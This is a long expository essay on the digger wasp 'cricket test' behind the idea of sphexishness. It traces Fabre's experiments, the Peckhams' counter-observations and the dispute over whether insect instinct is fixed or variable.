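# The digger wasp routine and the idea of sphexishness

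## The digger wasp's nest and the cricket test

Digger wasps are solitary wasps that dig nests and stock them with paralysed insects for their young. In a story that philosophers and cognitive scientists have told for decades, a digger wasp leaves a cricket at the mouth of her burrow, goes in to inspect the nest, and comes out to drag the cricket in. If somebody moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the mouth and goes in to check again. In the story, she repeats this forty times without ever pulling the cricket straight in.

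The story is a stock example of behaviour that looks clever but is mechanical, and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexishness" from it, after the wasp genus *Sphex*. But the observations behind it were mixed. In *The Hunting Wasps* (1916), a translation of essays he published in 1879, the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre described one wasp that repeated the check forty times. He also described a colony of the same species in which one wasp after another stopped checking after a few trials and took the cricket in.

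The experimenter interrupts a few seconds of a month's work, and those seconds are hard to judge without knowing the rest of it.

### A month of digging and hunting

Fabre studied the yellow-winged Sphex, a wasp that hunts crickets in the south of France. The adults come out of the ground at the end of July and spend August feeding at flowers. The females start to dig at the beginning of September, mostly in groups of ten or twenty on one patch of sunny, sandy ground, each at her own burrow. They finish by the end of the month.

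A female loosens the soil with her jaws and forelegs and sweeps it out behind her. In a few hours she digs a passage that runs level for two or three inches, bends, slopes down for another two or three, and ends in an oval cell. Related species dig slightly different nests. In *Tool Use in Digger Wasps*, the zoologist H. Jane Brockmann (1985) describes the usual nest of *Sphex* and its relatives, including the genus *Ammophila*, as a long straight tunnel with a side-tunnel at right angles and a brood chamber at the end.

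Then the wasp goes hunting. To see the attack up close, Fabre waited until a wasp had left her paralysed cricket at the entrance and gone below, then replaced the cricket with a live one. The wasp chased it, threw it on its back and pinned it. She stung it under the neck, then in the joint behind the first segment of the thorax, then towards the abdomen. Fabre connected the three stings with the three separate nerve centres that work a cricket's three pairs of legs, though on other occasions he could count only two stings. The stings paralyse the cricket but do not kill it. Its abdomen still heaves from time to time and its antennae quiver, and Fabre kept stung crickets fresh in glass tubes for a month and a half. A larva feeds for less than two weeks, so its food stays fresh throughout, and the paralysed cricket cannot shake it off.

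The cricket weighs several times as much as the wasp. She flies with it in stages and covers the last stretch on foot, straddling the cricket and hauling it by one antenna. At the burrow she sets it down so that its antennae touch the edge of the hole and goes down alone. A few seconds later her head appears at the entrance. She takes hold of the antennae and pulls the cricket in.

That short trip alone is called the inspection visit, though Fabre was unsure that inspection was its purpose. The tunnel is wide enough for the wasp to drag the cricket straight down, or to back in and pull it after her, and most of the other hunting wasps he had watched carried their prey in directly. He guessed that she might be looking for an intruder. The obvious candidates were flies that lay their eggs on other insects' provisions, but those flies wait outside and never enter the burrow, and a cricket left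 unguarded at the entrance gives them a chance to lay. His only positive evidence was that he once found a smaller wasp, of the genus *Tachytes*, calmly sealing a burrow that held four crickets, while a Sphex that seemed to be the owner repeatedly rushed at her and retreated. He offered his explanation as a suspicion and said that he despaired of ever knowing the answer.

The wasp stacks her crickets on their backs with their heads at the far end of the cell. She lays one egg on the breast of one cricket, close to the wounds, where the cricket no longer reacts to a bite. A cell usually holds four crickets, though Fabre also found cells with three or two. Larvae that he raised by hand ate four and barely touched a fifth. The wasp walls up the full cell and digs another beside it, and most burrows end up with three cells. Fabre estimated from dissections that each wasp lays about thirty eggs.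 She therefore needs about ten burrows in a month, which leaves her at most two or three days, including any bad weather, to dig each one and stock it with about a dozen crickets.

When the last cell is full, the wasp closes the burrow for good. Fabre's wasps swept the heaped sand back down the passage and strengthened it with gravel. Brockmann, who saw several hundred nests closed, divides the process in *Sphex* and its relatives into stages. The wasp may block the bottom of the burrow, though most species skip this. She fills the main tunnel, packing the soil by pressing it with her head, then levels the entrance and scatters soil and debris over it. The finished plug is so compact that a person digging up the nest can hardly tell it from the surrounding soil. While she is still hunting, she closes the nest much more simply. A *Sphex* scrapes a little soil across the side-tunnel and leaves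 the main tunnel open, whereas an *Ammophila* usually covers the hole with a pebble that fits it.

The egg hatches in three or four days. The larva eats the crickets in ten to twelve days, then spins a cocoon and stays in it through the winter. It turns into a pupa in June and digs itself out as an adult at the end of July. The mother died in the first cold weather of the previous autumn, so no older wasp is alive to show the new females how to dig, where to sting or what to do with a cricket at the nest entrance.

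### The cricket test

The philosopher Fred Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, gave Fabre's experiment the name "cricket test", and the name covers versions with caterpillars and grasshoppers too. The experimenter waits until the wasp has set her prey down at the entrance and gone below. He moves the prey a few inches, to a place where she can still find it. She comes up, looks about, finds the prey and drags it back to the entrance. What she does next is the result of the trial:

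- She leaves the prey at the entrance and goes down alone again. The experimenter can then move it once more and run another trial.
- She takes the prey into the burrow without another inspection visit, which ends the test. This is what "breaking the routine" means here.

There is also a third possible outcome, since she may stop looking for the prey and give up. A teaching page, NC State University's *Case Study*, reports the whole range from a single species: some wasps repeat the visit, some abandon the nest, and some drag the prey straight down. (The same page assigns Fabre's experiment to the Languedocian Sphex. His own account of it concerns the yellow-winged species.)

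One trial in which a wasp takes the prey straight in is enough to show that she can, but no number of repeated visits can show that she never would, because the experimenter eventually stops. Fabre ran out of patience after forty trials, so we know only that his wasp would repeat the visit at least forty times. A count of repetitions should also come with the number of wasps tested, because the popular story describes only one wasp and readers can easily assume that the whole species behaves as she did.

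### Instinct and the fixed action pattern

An instinct, in the ordinary sense, is a disposition to do something elaborate without having learned it. Fabre used the word in that sense, but he also claimed that instinct works faultlessly in an animal's usual routine and fails when that routine is disturbed. Ethologists, who study animal behaviour in nature, wanted a term that assumed less theory, and in the mid-twentieth century a group of them settled on "fixed action pattern". Lancaster University's glossary entry *Fixed action pattern (FAP)* defines it as stereotyped behaviour whose form comes from impulses generated in the central nervous system and depends little on learning. A particular stimulus, called the releaser or sign stimulus, normally sets it off. Konrad Lorenz, one of the founders of ethology, added that once triggered, such a pattern continues to the end without further guidance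 from the surroundings.

NC State University treats the wasp's provisioning as a series of these patterns, and says that only the sight of prey within reach of the entrance triggers Fabre's wasp to pull it in. This could explain how the cricket test traps her. If the cricket is out of reach when she comes up, the trigger for pulling is missing. She fetches the cricket, which puts her back at the point in the series where she sets it down and goes below. The account fits the wasps that repeat the visit, but it needs some addition to explain the wasps that break the routine, because they act differently in the same situation on a later trial.

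Other ethologists came to think that "fixed" was the wrong word. In a chapter of *How Animals Communicate*, George Barlow objects that it implies a sameness observers seldom find. He gathered measurements of how long particular displays and feeding movements last, and calculated the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean. It was usually between 15 and 35 percent, although much of the data combined several animals, which inflates the spread. In 1968 he had proposed "modal action pattern" instead, for a movement with a typical form around which individual performances vary. According to Lancaster University, the newer term is tending to replace the older one.

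Both terms apply most naturally to a single movement, such as a peck or a bow, whereas the cricket test is about the order of several movements. A wasp might drag a cricket in exactly the same way every time and still be able to skip the visit beforehand, or she might vary all her movements and never skip it. A wasp in the test also responds to the interruption. She registers that the cricket has gone, searches for it and brings it back. If any part of her behaviour is fixed, it is what she does after that.

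### Three questions in one story

People who tell the story usually conclude that the wasp's behaviour is rigid, that it is badly suited to its purpose, and that she does not understand what she is doing. Each of these conclusions could be true without the others, and each needs different evidence.

Rigidity is the easiest to investigate, since it is mostly a matter of counting. But researchers have to specify the behaviour, because a wasp that repeats the inspection visit fifteen times may be quite variable an hour later. Brockmann found that nest closing varies a great deal from one occasion to the next. Individuals sometimes pack the soil for a long time and sometimes only half fill the burrow.

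Whether the repetition is badly suited to its purpose depends on what the visit is for, and Keijzer reports later fieldwork that suggests it may be useful. Brockmann argued that prey easily jams in the tunnel if the wasp pulls it in backwards, and that repositioning it and going in again was almost certainly an adaptive response to this. Walter Teschner, who studied *Ammophila* in the 1950s, noticed that some wasps use the trip below to turn round, so that they come out head first and ready to grip the prey. Those wasps go down again to get into position, whatever else they may learn about the nest.

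A visit also takes much less time than replacing lost prey. By Fabre's account it lasts a few seconds, whereas losing the prey means another hunt. *Activity Patterns in a Nesting Aggregation of Sphex pensylvanicus L* (Kurczewski, 1997) reports that nine females of that related species took 43 minutes on average between deliveries. If visits save even a small fraction of the prey, they are probably worth the time. But leaving the prey outside also puts it at risk. Flies can get to it, and Fabre found paralysed crickets at the foot of sloping banks that had rolled away while the wasps were elsewhere. The cricket test alone can't show whether visits do more good than harm, because the only danger in it is a man who keeps moving the cricket, which probably few wasps have faced.

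Whether the wasp understands what she is doing is a harder question. Keijzer quotes two philosophers who take the story at face value. Ruth Millikan writes that the wasp seems not to understand the purpose of her activity well enough to know when she has achieved it, and Peter Carruthers writes that she appears to have no conception of the overall goal. They may well be right about wasps, but the repetition supports their view only if an animal that understood the goal would have stopped, which depends on whether the repetition serves a purpose. A pilot who loses her place in a checklist starts again from the top, even though she understands what she is doing.

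Breaking the routine is only weak evidence that a wasp understands its situation. A wasp that skips the visit on the fifth trial may have grasped that the burrow is still empty, or its urge to go below may have worn off with repetition, as many responses do in very simple animals. The cricket test, as described, does not distinguish between these explanations.

Observers have also disagreed about how digger wasps close their nests. Some *Ammophila* pick up a pebble in their jaws and pound the soil with it. According to Brockmann, several early writers took this as a sign of highly flexible, even intellectual, powers, while others called it an instinctive act typical of the species. She suggests that these wasps, which are slender and light, may need the added weight of a pebble to press the soil hard enough. The pebble can weigh ten times as much as the wasp.

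## Fabre's experiments of 1879

Fabre published the cricket test in 1879, in the first volume of his *Souvenirs entomologiques*. He didn't date the tests, though they ran over at least two nesting seasons. He described the test at the end of his chapter on the yellow-winged Sphex and returned to it in a later chapter, "The Ignorance of Instinct", alongside several other ways of interfering with a wasp at work. Some of those produced stranger behaviour than the repeated visit. He reported his tests as stories and gave few counts, so the number of wasps used for each result is usually unknown.

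### Three colonies

Fabre starts with a wasp that repeated the visit about forty times. His phrase, "une quarantaine de fois", is approximate, but the 1916 translation has the more exact-sounding "forty times over".

He then tested other wasps in the same colony, and all of them behaved the same way. He does not say how many he tested or how long he persisted with each. The result bothered him, and he wondered whether an insect follows a course that no circumstances can alter and whether it can learn anything from experience.

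The next year he went back to the same spot, where a new generation was digging. These wasps repeated the visit just as persistently.

Fabre then found another colony some distance away. The first wasp he tested there went down into the burrow alone two or three times, then straddled the cricket, took hold of its antennae and dragged it straight in. Fabre wrote that this time the experimenter was the fool. The wasp's neighbours did the same, some sooner and some later, and Fabre mentions no exceptions.

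The next day he tried a third place, where the wasps went back to repeating the visit. In the 1916 translation, he uses "another Cricket" and succeeds every time. In French he wrote only that the test worked "indéfiniment", and he doesn't give the number of wasps in either version. He called the colony a village of Boeotians, after the people whom other ancient Greeks mocked as slow.

Fabre concluded that the colonies differed because wasps inherit their cunning from their parents. Young wasps nest where their parents nested, so he treated each colony as a separate family line. He wrote that some "tribes" are sharp and others dull, just as people's wits vary from one province to another.

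His evidence for inheritance is that the first site gave the same result two years running. But the second generation shared both ground and ancestors with the first. If something about the soil, the slope or the local parasites made it worth going below again, wasps from any family might have done it there. Moving cocoons from one site to the other would have helped separate the two explanations.

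The figure of forty also applies to only one wasp. Fabre gives no count of trials for the other wasps at the first site or for any at the third. If he tested some of them only five or six times, he would have mistaken a colony of slow learners for one that never learned.

In the later chapter, Fabre called the wasps that saw through the trick revolutionaries and said that they were the minority, while the majority were "mulish conservatives". Keijzer points out that Fabre gave no reason for treating the conservatives as typical. By his own account, two colonies of the yellow-winged Sphex repeated the visit and one did not. That is a slim majority, and he had found the flexible colony by luck. One more like it would have made a tie.

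### The intruder hypothesis

Fabre suspected that the wasp goes down into her burrow to look for intruders. His main evidence was that he had seen a smaller wasp, a Black Tachytes, sealing a burrow while a Sphex fussed around her. He argued plausibly that the burrow was stolen, because it was as wide as the Sphex burrows around it and held too many crickets. There were four, far more than a Tachytes larva could need, since it is at most half the size of a Sphex larva.

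Fabre also had some weaker evidence. Several times he had seen a Black Tachytes dragging a cricket by one antenna and wandering along the ruts in the road, as if she had no burrow to take it to, and he had seen one leave her cricket on a rubbish heap. He had never seen the species dig. He therefore wondered whether the crickets had been stolen from the burrow entrance while a Sphex was below. He also suspected a second species of Tachytes, mainly because its prey resembled that of another Sphex.

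These observations are better evidence that thieves exist than that the inspection visit protects against them. In the one dispute Fabre watched, finding the thief did not help the Sphex, because she always backed off. If Tachytes do steal crickets from burrow entrances, the visit gives them the chance. Fabre had made the same point about the parasitic flies but did not apply it to Tachytes.

In a later essay, *The Tachytes*, Fabre wrote that the dispute over the burrow was still the only one he had seen. He knew nothing of the Black Tachytes' nest or larvae, and the species still puzzled him. He did clear another member of the genus, Panzer's Tachytes, of the same suspicion, after satisfying himself that she catches her own prey.

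### Scissors, forceps and an empty nest

"The Ignorance of Instinct" begins with a wasp handling a threat fairly well. A Languedocian Sphex, dragging her prey home, finds a praying mantis on a blade of grass above her path. She drops the prey, rushes at the mantis and strikes it. The mantis stays where it is, so she picks up her prey and passes underneath with her head turned towards the danger. Fabre then describes four numbered experiments, which he meant to show how helpless such a wasp becomes when something happens outside her normal routine.

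The Languedocian Sphex hunts ephippigers, which are fat, slow bush-crickets. After each catch, she digs a new hole close by, with a passage an inch or two long and a single chamber.

In the first experiment, Fabre waited until one of these wasps had hauled an ephippiger by its antennae to within a few inches of her burrow, then cut the antennae off with scissors. She went back and gripped a stump about a millimetre long. When he cut the stumps level with the head, she took hold of a palp, one of the small feelers around the mouth, and carried on hauling.

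At the burrow the wasp set down her prey, an ephippiger, and went in alone. While she was below, Fabre cut off all its palps and moved it about half a yard away. When she came up she found nothing to hold at the head end. She tried several times to seize the head itself, but her jaws were too small and slipped off. Then she drew aside and began to clean herself, which Fabre took as a sign that she was giving up. He held a leg to her jaws, then the tip of the long egg-laying tube, and she refused both. Thinking he might have upset her, he went for a walk. When he returned two hours later, the wasp had gone, the burrow was open and the ephippiger lay where he had left it.

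Fabre concluded that taking a leg in place of an antenna was completely beyond the wasp. The experiment does show a limit, but she had found a way around the problem twice before she reached it. Every handle she accepted was on the head, which is a sensible place to look because she pulls her prey in head first. Fabre estimated that a front leg would have served almost as well. Giving up may not have lost her much either, because she left behind only one ephippiger and a hastily dug hole.

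In the second experiment, a Languedocian Sphex had stored an ephippiger, laid an egg on it and begun the last step of her work, filling the passage. Fabre pushed her aside, cleared the passage with a knife and took out the ephippiger, with the egg still on it, while she waited beside him. When he moved away, she went in, stayed for a few moments, came out and started to fill the passage again. She finished as carefully as if the egg were still there, then flew off.

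Fabre argued against the possibility that the wasp had sealed the empty burrow to save it for her next catch, because this species digs a new burrow for every catch and the solid plug filled the whole passage. Some digger wasps use only light covers while they are out hunting. He also left the burrow undisturbed for nearly a week, then found it still sealed and empty.

Fabre refused to believe that the wasp had failed to notice the theft, since she had just been inside. In his view, each of a wasp's instinctive acts commits her to the next. She had hunted and laid her egg, so she had to close the nest, whatever had happened to the egg since. But a wasp can enter a cell without checking what is in it. The experiment does not distinguish a wasp that fails to notice the theft from one that notices and closes the burrow anyway.

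For the third experiment Fabre turned to the White-edged Sphex, which digs a vertical shaft and then catches a locust nearby. She often visits the burrow repeatedly even without interference. On the way home she puts the locust down, runs to the burrow, pokes her head in or goes partway down, comes back, drags the locust a bit closer and runs off again. Fabre thought she might make the first trip to check that the entrance was clear, but he could not explain the others. He wondered whether she forgets each visit as soon as she has made it. At least in this species, then, the cricket test may only prolong something the wasp does anyway.

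Fabre tested this wasp by pulling the locust back while she was underground. Each time, she went down alone again, though he does not say how many times he repeated the test. During one of her visits underground, he took the locust away for good. She came up, searched for a long time, went below once more and reappeared a few moments later. She then filled the shaft with dust and gravel, as a wasp does when closing a finished nest. This species makes one cell and puts one locust in it, so the nest she sealed was empty.

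Fabre saw this as an exact repeat of what the robbed Languedocian Sphex had done, but it fits his chain of acts less well than he thought. The robbed wasp had stored her prey and laid her egg before she closed the nest. The White-edged Sphex had done neither, assuming that she lays on the stored prey as her relatives do. If each act sets off the next, she should have stopped when the locust vanished, because the act that normally comes before closing had never happened. Instead she skipped to closing the nest, which was useless but not the next step in a fixed order.

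Fabre's fourth "experiment" is an inference from counting crickets. The yellow-winged Sphex stocks several cells in one burrow and keeps returning to it, so Fabre could not easily tell whether she would close an empty cell by mistake. He looked instead at finished cells that held fewer than the usual four crickets. Their larvae ate four when he offered them, as the others did, and the crickets were all about the same size, so he blamed the shortfall on crickets that had rolled down the banks, where passing wasps ignored them. He concluded that the wasp makes a set number of hunting trips and then closes the cell without checking how many crickets have arrived.

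That could be right, but Fabre never reports watching a wasp lose a cricket and then seal the cell with one too few. A larva that eats four crickets also may not need all four. Fabre found uneven rations in other wasps too. In his essay on the Tachytes, he counted two to four locusts per cell in one species and three to sixteen young mantises in another, and he treated the variation as an unsolved puzzle.

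The two cases of sealing show more rigidity than the cricket test does. A wasp that repeats the inspection visit still has a cricket to store, and going below again might do her some good. Fabre could think of nothing a wasp gains by carefully sealing an empty nest, and she does it just after she has been inside. The evidence for sealing is thinner, though, because Fabre describes each case in a single wasp. He had needed a third site visit over two seasons to find yellow-winged wasps that broke the routine, and he made no comparable search for wasps that would leave an empty nest open.

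The other two results do not show more rigid behaviour than the cricket test. The wasp with the mutilated ephippiger changed her grip as soon as she had to, and failed only when there was nothing left on the head to hold. The uneven cells may show that wasps cannot keep count of their stores. That would be a limit on what they can detect, and would not necessarily make their behaviour more fixed.

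### The test on a Tachytes

Fabre later tried the cricket test on Panzer's Tachytes, the species he had cleared of theft. She digs a burrow about an inch deep on a hard roadside bank, away from other wasps of her species, and keeps it covered with a small flat stone and some gravel while she hunts. She too leaves her prey, a locust, at the entrance and goes in alone before pulling it down.

Each time Fabre moved the locust, the wasp repeated her visit to the burrow. This shows that the repetition is not limited to the genus *Sphex*. As with the White-edged Sphex, Fabre does not say how many times he tried, so the result cannot be compared with the forty trials.

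Another Tachytes, a mantis-hunter, flies home with her prey and drags it straight in. Fabre found about a hundred females of this species nesting in barely a square yard of sand, whereas Panzer's Tachytes nests alone. If the visit served to catch intruding neighbours, one might expect the crowded species to make it and the solitary one to skip it. The comparison does not support the intruder hypothesis, though two species are too few to settle the question and they differ in other ways.

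Fabre also misremembered, or at least simplified, his own results. He wrote that Panzer's Tachytes was like the yellow-winged Sphex, a narrow conservative "learning nothing and forgetting nothing". Yet he had watched a whole colony of yellow-winged wasps stop going down alone after a few trials. Later writers who left that colony out of the story made the same omission as Fabre.

### Instinct against evolution

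Fabre concluded that instinct fully equips an insect for its fixed routine but not at all for anything outside it. The cricket test and the sealed nests supported his claim about the limits of instinct. To show how well it works within the routine, he relied on other experiments, mostly on how wasps paralyse their prey.

The best of these concerns *Cerceris*, a genus of hunting wasps. Eight of its species were known to hunt beetles, and they took only weevils and buprestids, two families that look nothing alike. Fabre learned from a work on beetle anatomy that the nerve centres that control movement lie close together in both families. He dipped a steel pen nib in ammonia and pricked various beetles behind the first pair of legs, near the spot where the wasp stings. Weevils and buprestids stopped moving at once, and so did scarabs, whose nerve centres are also close together. They stayed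 limp and fresh for at least three weeks, and some for two months. Ground beetles, whose nerve centres lie further apart, went into convulsions and recovered within hours. So the wasps were choosing beetles that one sting can paralyse. One sting would paralyse scarabs too, but Fabre noted that most are too big for the wasp and that many live in dung.

He also showed how well the sting preserves the prey. He kept two healthy ephippigers without food, and they died after four and five days. One that a Sphex had stung lived into its eighteenth day, because it hardly moved and so used up its reserves slowly.

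Fabre took results like these as evidence against evolution. According to Keijzer, he believed that God had created each species together with its behaviour, and argued that the instincts of these wasps could never have varied much, because any deviation would have meant extinction. The stinging understandably impressed him, since prey that can still kick may crush the egg, and prey that dies rots before the larva has finished eating. A wasp whose technique was only partly right would seem to leave no offspring.

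The wasp's failures also helped Fabre's case, because if she cannot work out that a leg will do in place of an antenna, it is hard to believe that her ancestors worked out where to sting a cricket and made it a habit. Fabre wrote that the wasp's faculties are blind, that experience cannot modify them, and that they are enough to keep the species going.

But natural selection requires inherited differences among wasps, not reasoning, and Fabre had claimed to find such differences. If craft passes from parents to offspring and some colonies have more of it than others, then instinct varies, and a change in conditions could favour one colony over another. His explanation of the cricket test therefore made his own position harder to defend. This was true even though he called the flexible wasps a minority, because selection can act on a rare trait as long as it is heritable.

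Charles Darwin admired Fabre's work. In *Letter of Charles Darwin to G.J. Romanes of April 16, 1881*, he told the biologist George Romanes that Fabre insisted strongly on the unvarying character of instinct yet showed "some variability", citing pages 176 and 177 of the book. Keijzer places the chapter's conclusion about instinct at page 179, so Darwin was probably referring to the passage on the revolutionaries and the conservatives.

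Darwin also suggested how the stinging could have evolved. Perhaps the wasps' ancestors simply killed their prey by stinging it in many places on its soft underside. Stinging one particular segment worked best, and the tendency to do so became hereditary, like the bulldog's tendency to seize a bull by the nose. From there it was a small step to prick the nerve centre more lightly, which gave the larvae fresh meat instead of dried meat. Darwin offered this as speculation, and it depends on larvae having once been able to survive on dead prey, even if fresh meat was better for them. He was more confident that the wasp needs no knowledge of anatomy. He had often watched gauchos in South America, who were not thought to have studied the spine, kill a struggling cow with a single knife thrust between its vertebrae.

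Fabre did not change his mind. Twenty years later, in his preface to *Insect life* (1901), an earlier English translation of Fabre, the entomologist David Sharp praised him as a superb and patient observer who drew his conclusions too quickly. Sharp called his philosophical position a "determined refusal to recognise evolution as a legitimate idea", and said no other naturalist of his generation shared it.

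## The Peckhams' reply and the dispute over fixed instinct

George and Elizabeth Peckham were a married couple of entomologists from Wisconsin. In *On the instincts and habits of the solitary wasps* (1898), they credited Fabre's essays with giving them the idea of studying these wasps and professed the deepest respect for him, though their conclusions differed widely from his. They accepted Darwin's theory and expected habits to vary from one animal to the next as much as bodies do. They thought few naturalists had noticed this variation because few had studied habits in enough detail.

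The Peckhams ran the cricket test themselves only after that book came out. In it, they listed eight "primary instincts" of solitary wasps, including the way a wasp takes prey into her nest, which they illustrated with Fabre's experiment. They wrote that the wasp must perform her acts in a certain order or she refuses to proceed.

### Four days with one wasp

They used a female *Sphex ichneumonea*, the great golden digger, a large brown and yellow wasp that stores grasshoppers. They described the test in a two-page note in 1900 and again at the end of a popular book. According to *Wasps, Social and Solitary* (Peckham and Peckham, 1905), they left the wasp alone on the first day to see what she normally did. She dropped her grasshopper about six inches from the nest, ran in and out again, then straddled the grasshopper and carried it to the entrance. She went down head first, turned around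 inside, came back up and pulled it in by the head.

On the second day, the Peckhams moved the grasshopper back five or six inches while the wasp was in her nest. She returned it to the entrance and went down alone, and she did the same on the next three trials. On the fifth, she seized it by the head and backed straight into the nest with it. The next day, after they had moved the grasshopper four times, she carried it in walking forwards. On the last day, she returned it to the entrance and went inside alone seven times before she backed in with it without going in first.

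The Peckhams could explain the change only by concluding that the wasp's "intelligence led her to adapt herself to circumstances". They wrote that she preferred the old way but was not bound to it.

The test shows that a *Sphex* can break the routine, and that the same wasp can do so three days in a row, which Fabre never reported checking. This refutes the rule the Peckhams had stated in 1898. It does not contradict Fabre's results, since he had already watched a whole colony break the routine. A test of one wasp also cannot show how common the ability is among golden diggers, or why some of Fabre's colonies kept to the routine. If the Peckhams had stopped after three trials each day, they would never have seen the wasp break it.

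The Peckhams' appeal to intelligence is harder to accept. If the wasp had worked out on the second day that the visit was pointless, she should have skipped it sooner on later days. She skipped it on the fifth trial in the first session, the fourth in the second and the eighth in the third. That looks more like an urge that weakens with repetition and recovers overnight than a lesson she remembered, although three sessions are too few to be sure.

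A fading urge may not fully explain her behaviour. She normally used the trip into the burrow to turn round, so when she skipped it she needed another way to get the grasshopper in. She used two, backing in on some days and walking in forwards on another. Both may already have been part of her repertoire, but the Peckhams could not have known, because they had watched her store only one grasshopper undisturbed.

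### Variability in *Ammophila*

The Peckhams based their larger case on *Ammophila urnaria*, a slender wasp about an inch long that usually stores two caterpillars in each nest. They wrote that here "the one preëminent, unmistakable, and ever present fact is variability".

The Peckhams drew every nest they opened. Each had a tunnel about an inch long leading to a pocket, but the nests differed in the slope of the tunnel, the shape of the pocket and the angle between the two. Most of the wasps closed the nest while they went hunting. One wedged a stone deep in the neck and filled the space above it with smaller stones and earth, while others fitted two or three lumps of earth just below the surface. Another closed her first nest, then dug a second a few inches away and left it wide open. The Peckhams suspected that she had been frightened by some lines they had drawn in the dust to mark the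 spot.

The final closing varied even more. One wasp finished in five minutes, while another packed and swept for an hour, then looked for something to put on top. She tried a leaf, which stuck in the ground, and a stone so heavy that she turned a somersault. She rejected a lump of earth before settling on a second leaf.

In 1898 the Peckhams described an *Ammophila* that pounded down the soil over her nest with a pebble, and called this the most conspicuous example of intelligence they had seen in a wasp. But they also quoted a published account by S. W. Williston of Kansas University, who had watched large numbers of a related species and described pressing the soil down with a small pebble as a regular stage in closing the nest. If most of those wasps did it, using a pebble looks more like an instinct of the species than an individual wasp's invention.

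The stinging mattered most to the argument, because Fabre had used it to show that instinct could never have varied. In his view, a wasp whose sting killed the caterpillar, or left it able to struggle, would lose her young and leave no descendants.

The Peckhams saw *urnaria* sting only three caterpillars, each in a different way. The first caterpillar received seven stings towards the two ends of its body and none in the middle. The second received seven in the front and middle segments, and then the wasp squeezed its neck a little with her jaws. The third received one sting and a long, hard squeezing. The third case is weaker evidence, because the Peckhams had offered the caterpillar to a wasp that had just stored her second caterpillar. She left it on the ground, so she may have had no use for it.

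The results of the stinging are better evidence. The Peckhams took fifteen caterpillars from nests. Some lived only three days, while others still showed signs of life after two weeks. One reared up violently when the newly hatched larva bit it, and another wriggled continuously, but neither shook off the larva. In more than one case the second caterpillar died and became discoloured before the larva had finished the first, but the larva ate it anyway and spun its cocoon as usual.

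Evidence from other wasps supported the same conclusion. Several of the species that the Peckhams studied killed nearly all their prey before storing it, and the spider-hunter *Agenia bombycina* cut off all her spider's legs to make it fit the cell. Since the eggs hatched in one to three days, the Peckhams saw no need for the prey to stay alive for weeks.

The Peckhams were pleased to have found so much variation in nine wasps and fifteen caterpillars. Even a small sample can refute a claim that there are no exceptions, because a few clear ones are enough. It is much less useful for estimating how often a wasp loses her young because of a careless sting. They dug the caterpillars up and watched them outside the burrow, and even there a slightly lower survival rate would have been easy to miss.

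### What natural selection needs

For natural selection to improve an instinct, some wasps have to perform it better than others, and their offspring have to inherit the difference. The less accurate versions must also work well enough for the lineage to survive while better ones spread. Fabre argued mainly against this last condition, and the Peckhams had a good reply. If larvae can grow up on a dead caterpillar or a wriggling one, the ancestors of today's wasps did not need a perfect sting.

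The Peckhams had much less evidence about inheritance, since they did not breed wasps or compare mothers with daughters. They described the characters of individual wasps, calling the one that spent an hour on her nest "an artist, an idealist". But they usually saw a wasp do a particular job only once, so they had little evidence that a wasp who was careful with one nest would be careful with the next.

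Their cricket test does not fill this gap, because it shows one wasp acting differently at different times, whereas selection acts on lasting, inherited differences between wasps. If every wasp in a species skipped the visit on exactly the fifth trial, each would change her behaviour, but there would be no differences between wasps for selection to act on. If routines instead varied from wasp to wasp, and each wasp inherited hers from her mother and could not alter it, no individual would ever adapt, but selection could still act on the variation. Fabre and the Peckhams both tended to treat fixity within a wasp's life and fixity across generations as one question.

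The Peckhams proposed a history for the stinging. The sting began as an egg-laying organ and later became a weapon. In their view, hunting wasps first used it to stop prey from resisting or escaping, and paralysis was a side effect. A limp caterpillar is also much easier to move, though an *Ammophila* may still spend an hour or two hauling it home. If larvae gained anything from prey that was both fresh and motionless, selection could gradually make the wasp's stinging more accurate, until it approached the precision Fabre reported in French species. The Peckhams preferred this to Darwin's suggestion that wasps had first killed their prey with many stings and then learned to prick more lightly.

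The account is plausible, but its later steps are conjecture, and the Peckhams' own finding that larvae do well on dead meat makes it less clear what would have driven the improvement. In his preface to the 1901 translation of Fabre, David Sharp complained about evolutionists who believed that repeating the words "natural selection" and "variation" explained everything, but the Peckhams had at least looked for variation in the field.

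The Peckhams also found support in Fabre's remark that the wasps that saw through his trick were a revolutionary minority. They asked whether it is not always the strong-minded few who direct the destiny of a race. In Darwinian terms, the few can shape a race's future only if they leave more offspring, and neither Fabre nor the Peckhams had shown that skipping the visit helps a wasp leave more.

### How other writers used the two results

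For twenty years Fabre's was the only result available. Keijzer names several authors who repeated it without mentioning his flexible colony, among them George Romanes in *Mental Evolution in Animals* (1883). Romanes was a committed Darwinian, and his book included an essay on instinct by Darwin himself, so hostility to evolution can't explain the omission. In a letter of 1881, Darwin had also directed him to evidence of variability in Fabre's book.

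Keijzer puts the Peckhams' 1898 book on the same list, which is a little harsh. Their description of the cricket test does omit Fabre's flexible wasps, but they had discussed those wasps two hundred pages earlier. They also gave the story a neater ending. In their version, the naturalist gives up and the wasp takes her prey in as usual, whereas Fabre's account of that wasp ends when he loses patience.

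In 1900, the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan became the first to spread the Peckhams' result. George Peckham had described the test to him in a letter, and Morgan printed this account straight after Fabre's forty repetitions. He concluded that the wasp is strongly but not absolutely bound to her usual order of acts, and that she is intelligent enough to change her procedure in an unfamiliar situation.

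Morgan called behaviour "instinctive" if it comes before experience and "intelligent" if experience has modified it. One of his examples was a chick that pecks at a ladybird, finds it disgusting and leaves the next one alone. By that standard a wasp could be intelligent without realising that somebody was moving her grasshopper. Fabre had credited his clever colony with much more when he wrote that those wasps discovered his treachery.

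The naturalist John Burroughs changed his mind altogether. He had written that he regarded insects as "perfect automata", but in his introduction to the 1905 book he admitted that he had not taken the Peckhams and their wasps into account.

Fabre and the Peckhams became the standard opponents in a debate about whether instinct is fixed or variable. According to Keijzer, psychologists such as William McDougall and Edwin Boring were still citing them in the late 1920s, and treated whether insect behaviour was fixed as open to discussion.

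The pairing made the two sides seem to disagree more than they did. Fabre had seen more wasps break the routine than the Peckhams had. The Peckhams classed most of what a wasp does as instinct and enjoyed describing cases where instinct failed. One of the spider-hunters they studied, *Pompilus biguttatus*, drags her prey backwards to the top of any obstacle in her path and then flies down towards her nest. This saves time if the obstacle is a tall plant, but one individual kept leaving her path to climb stones and plants three or four inches to the side.

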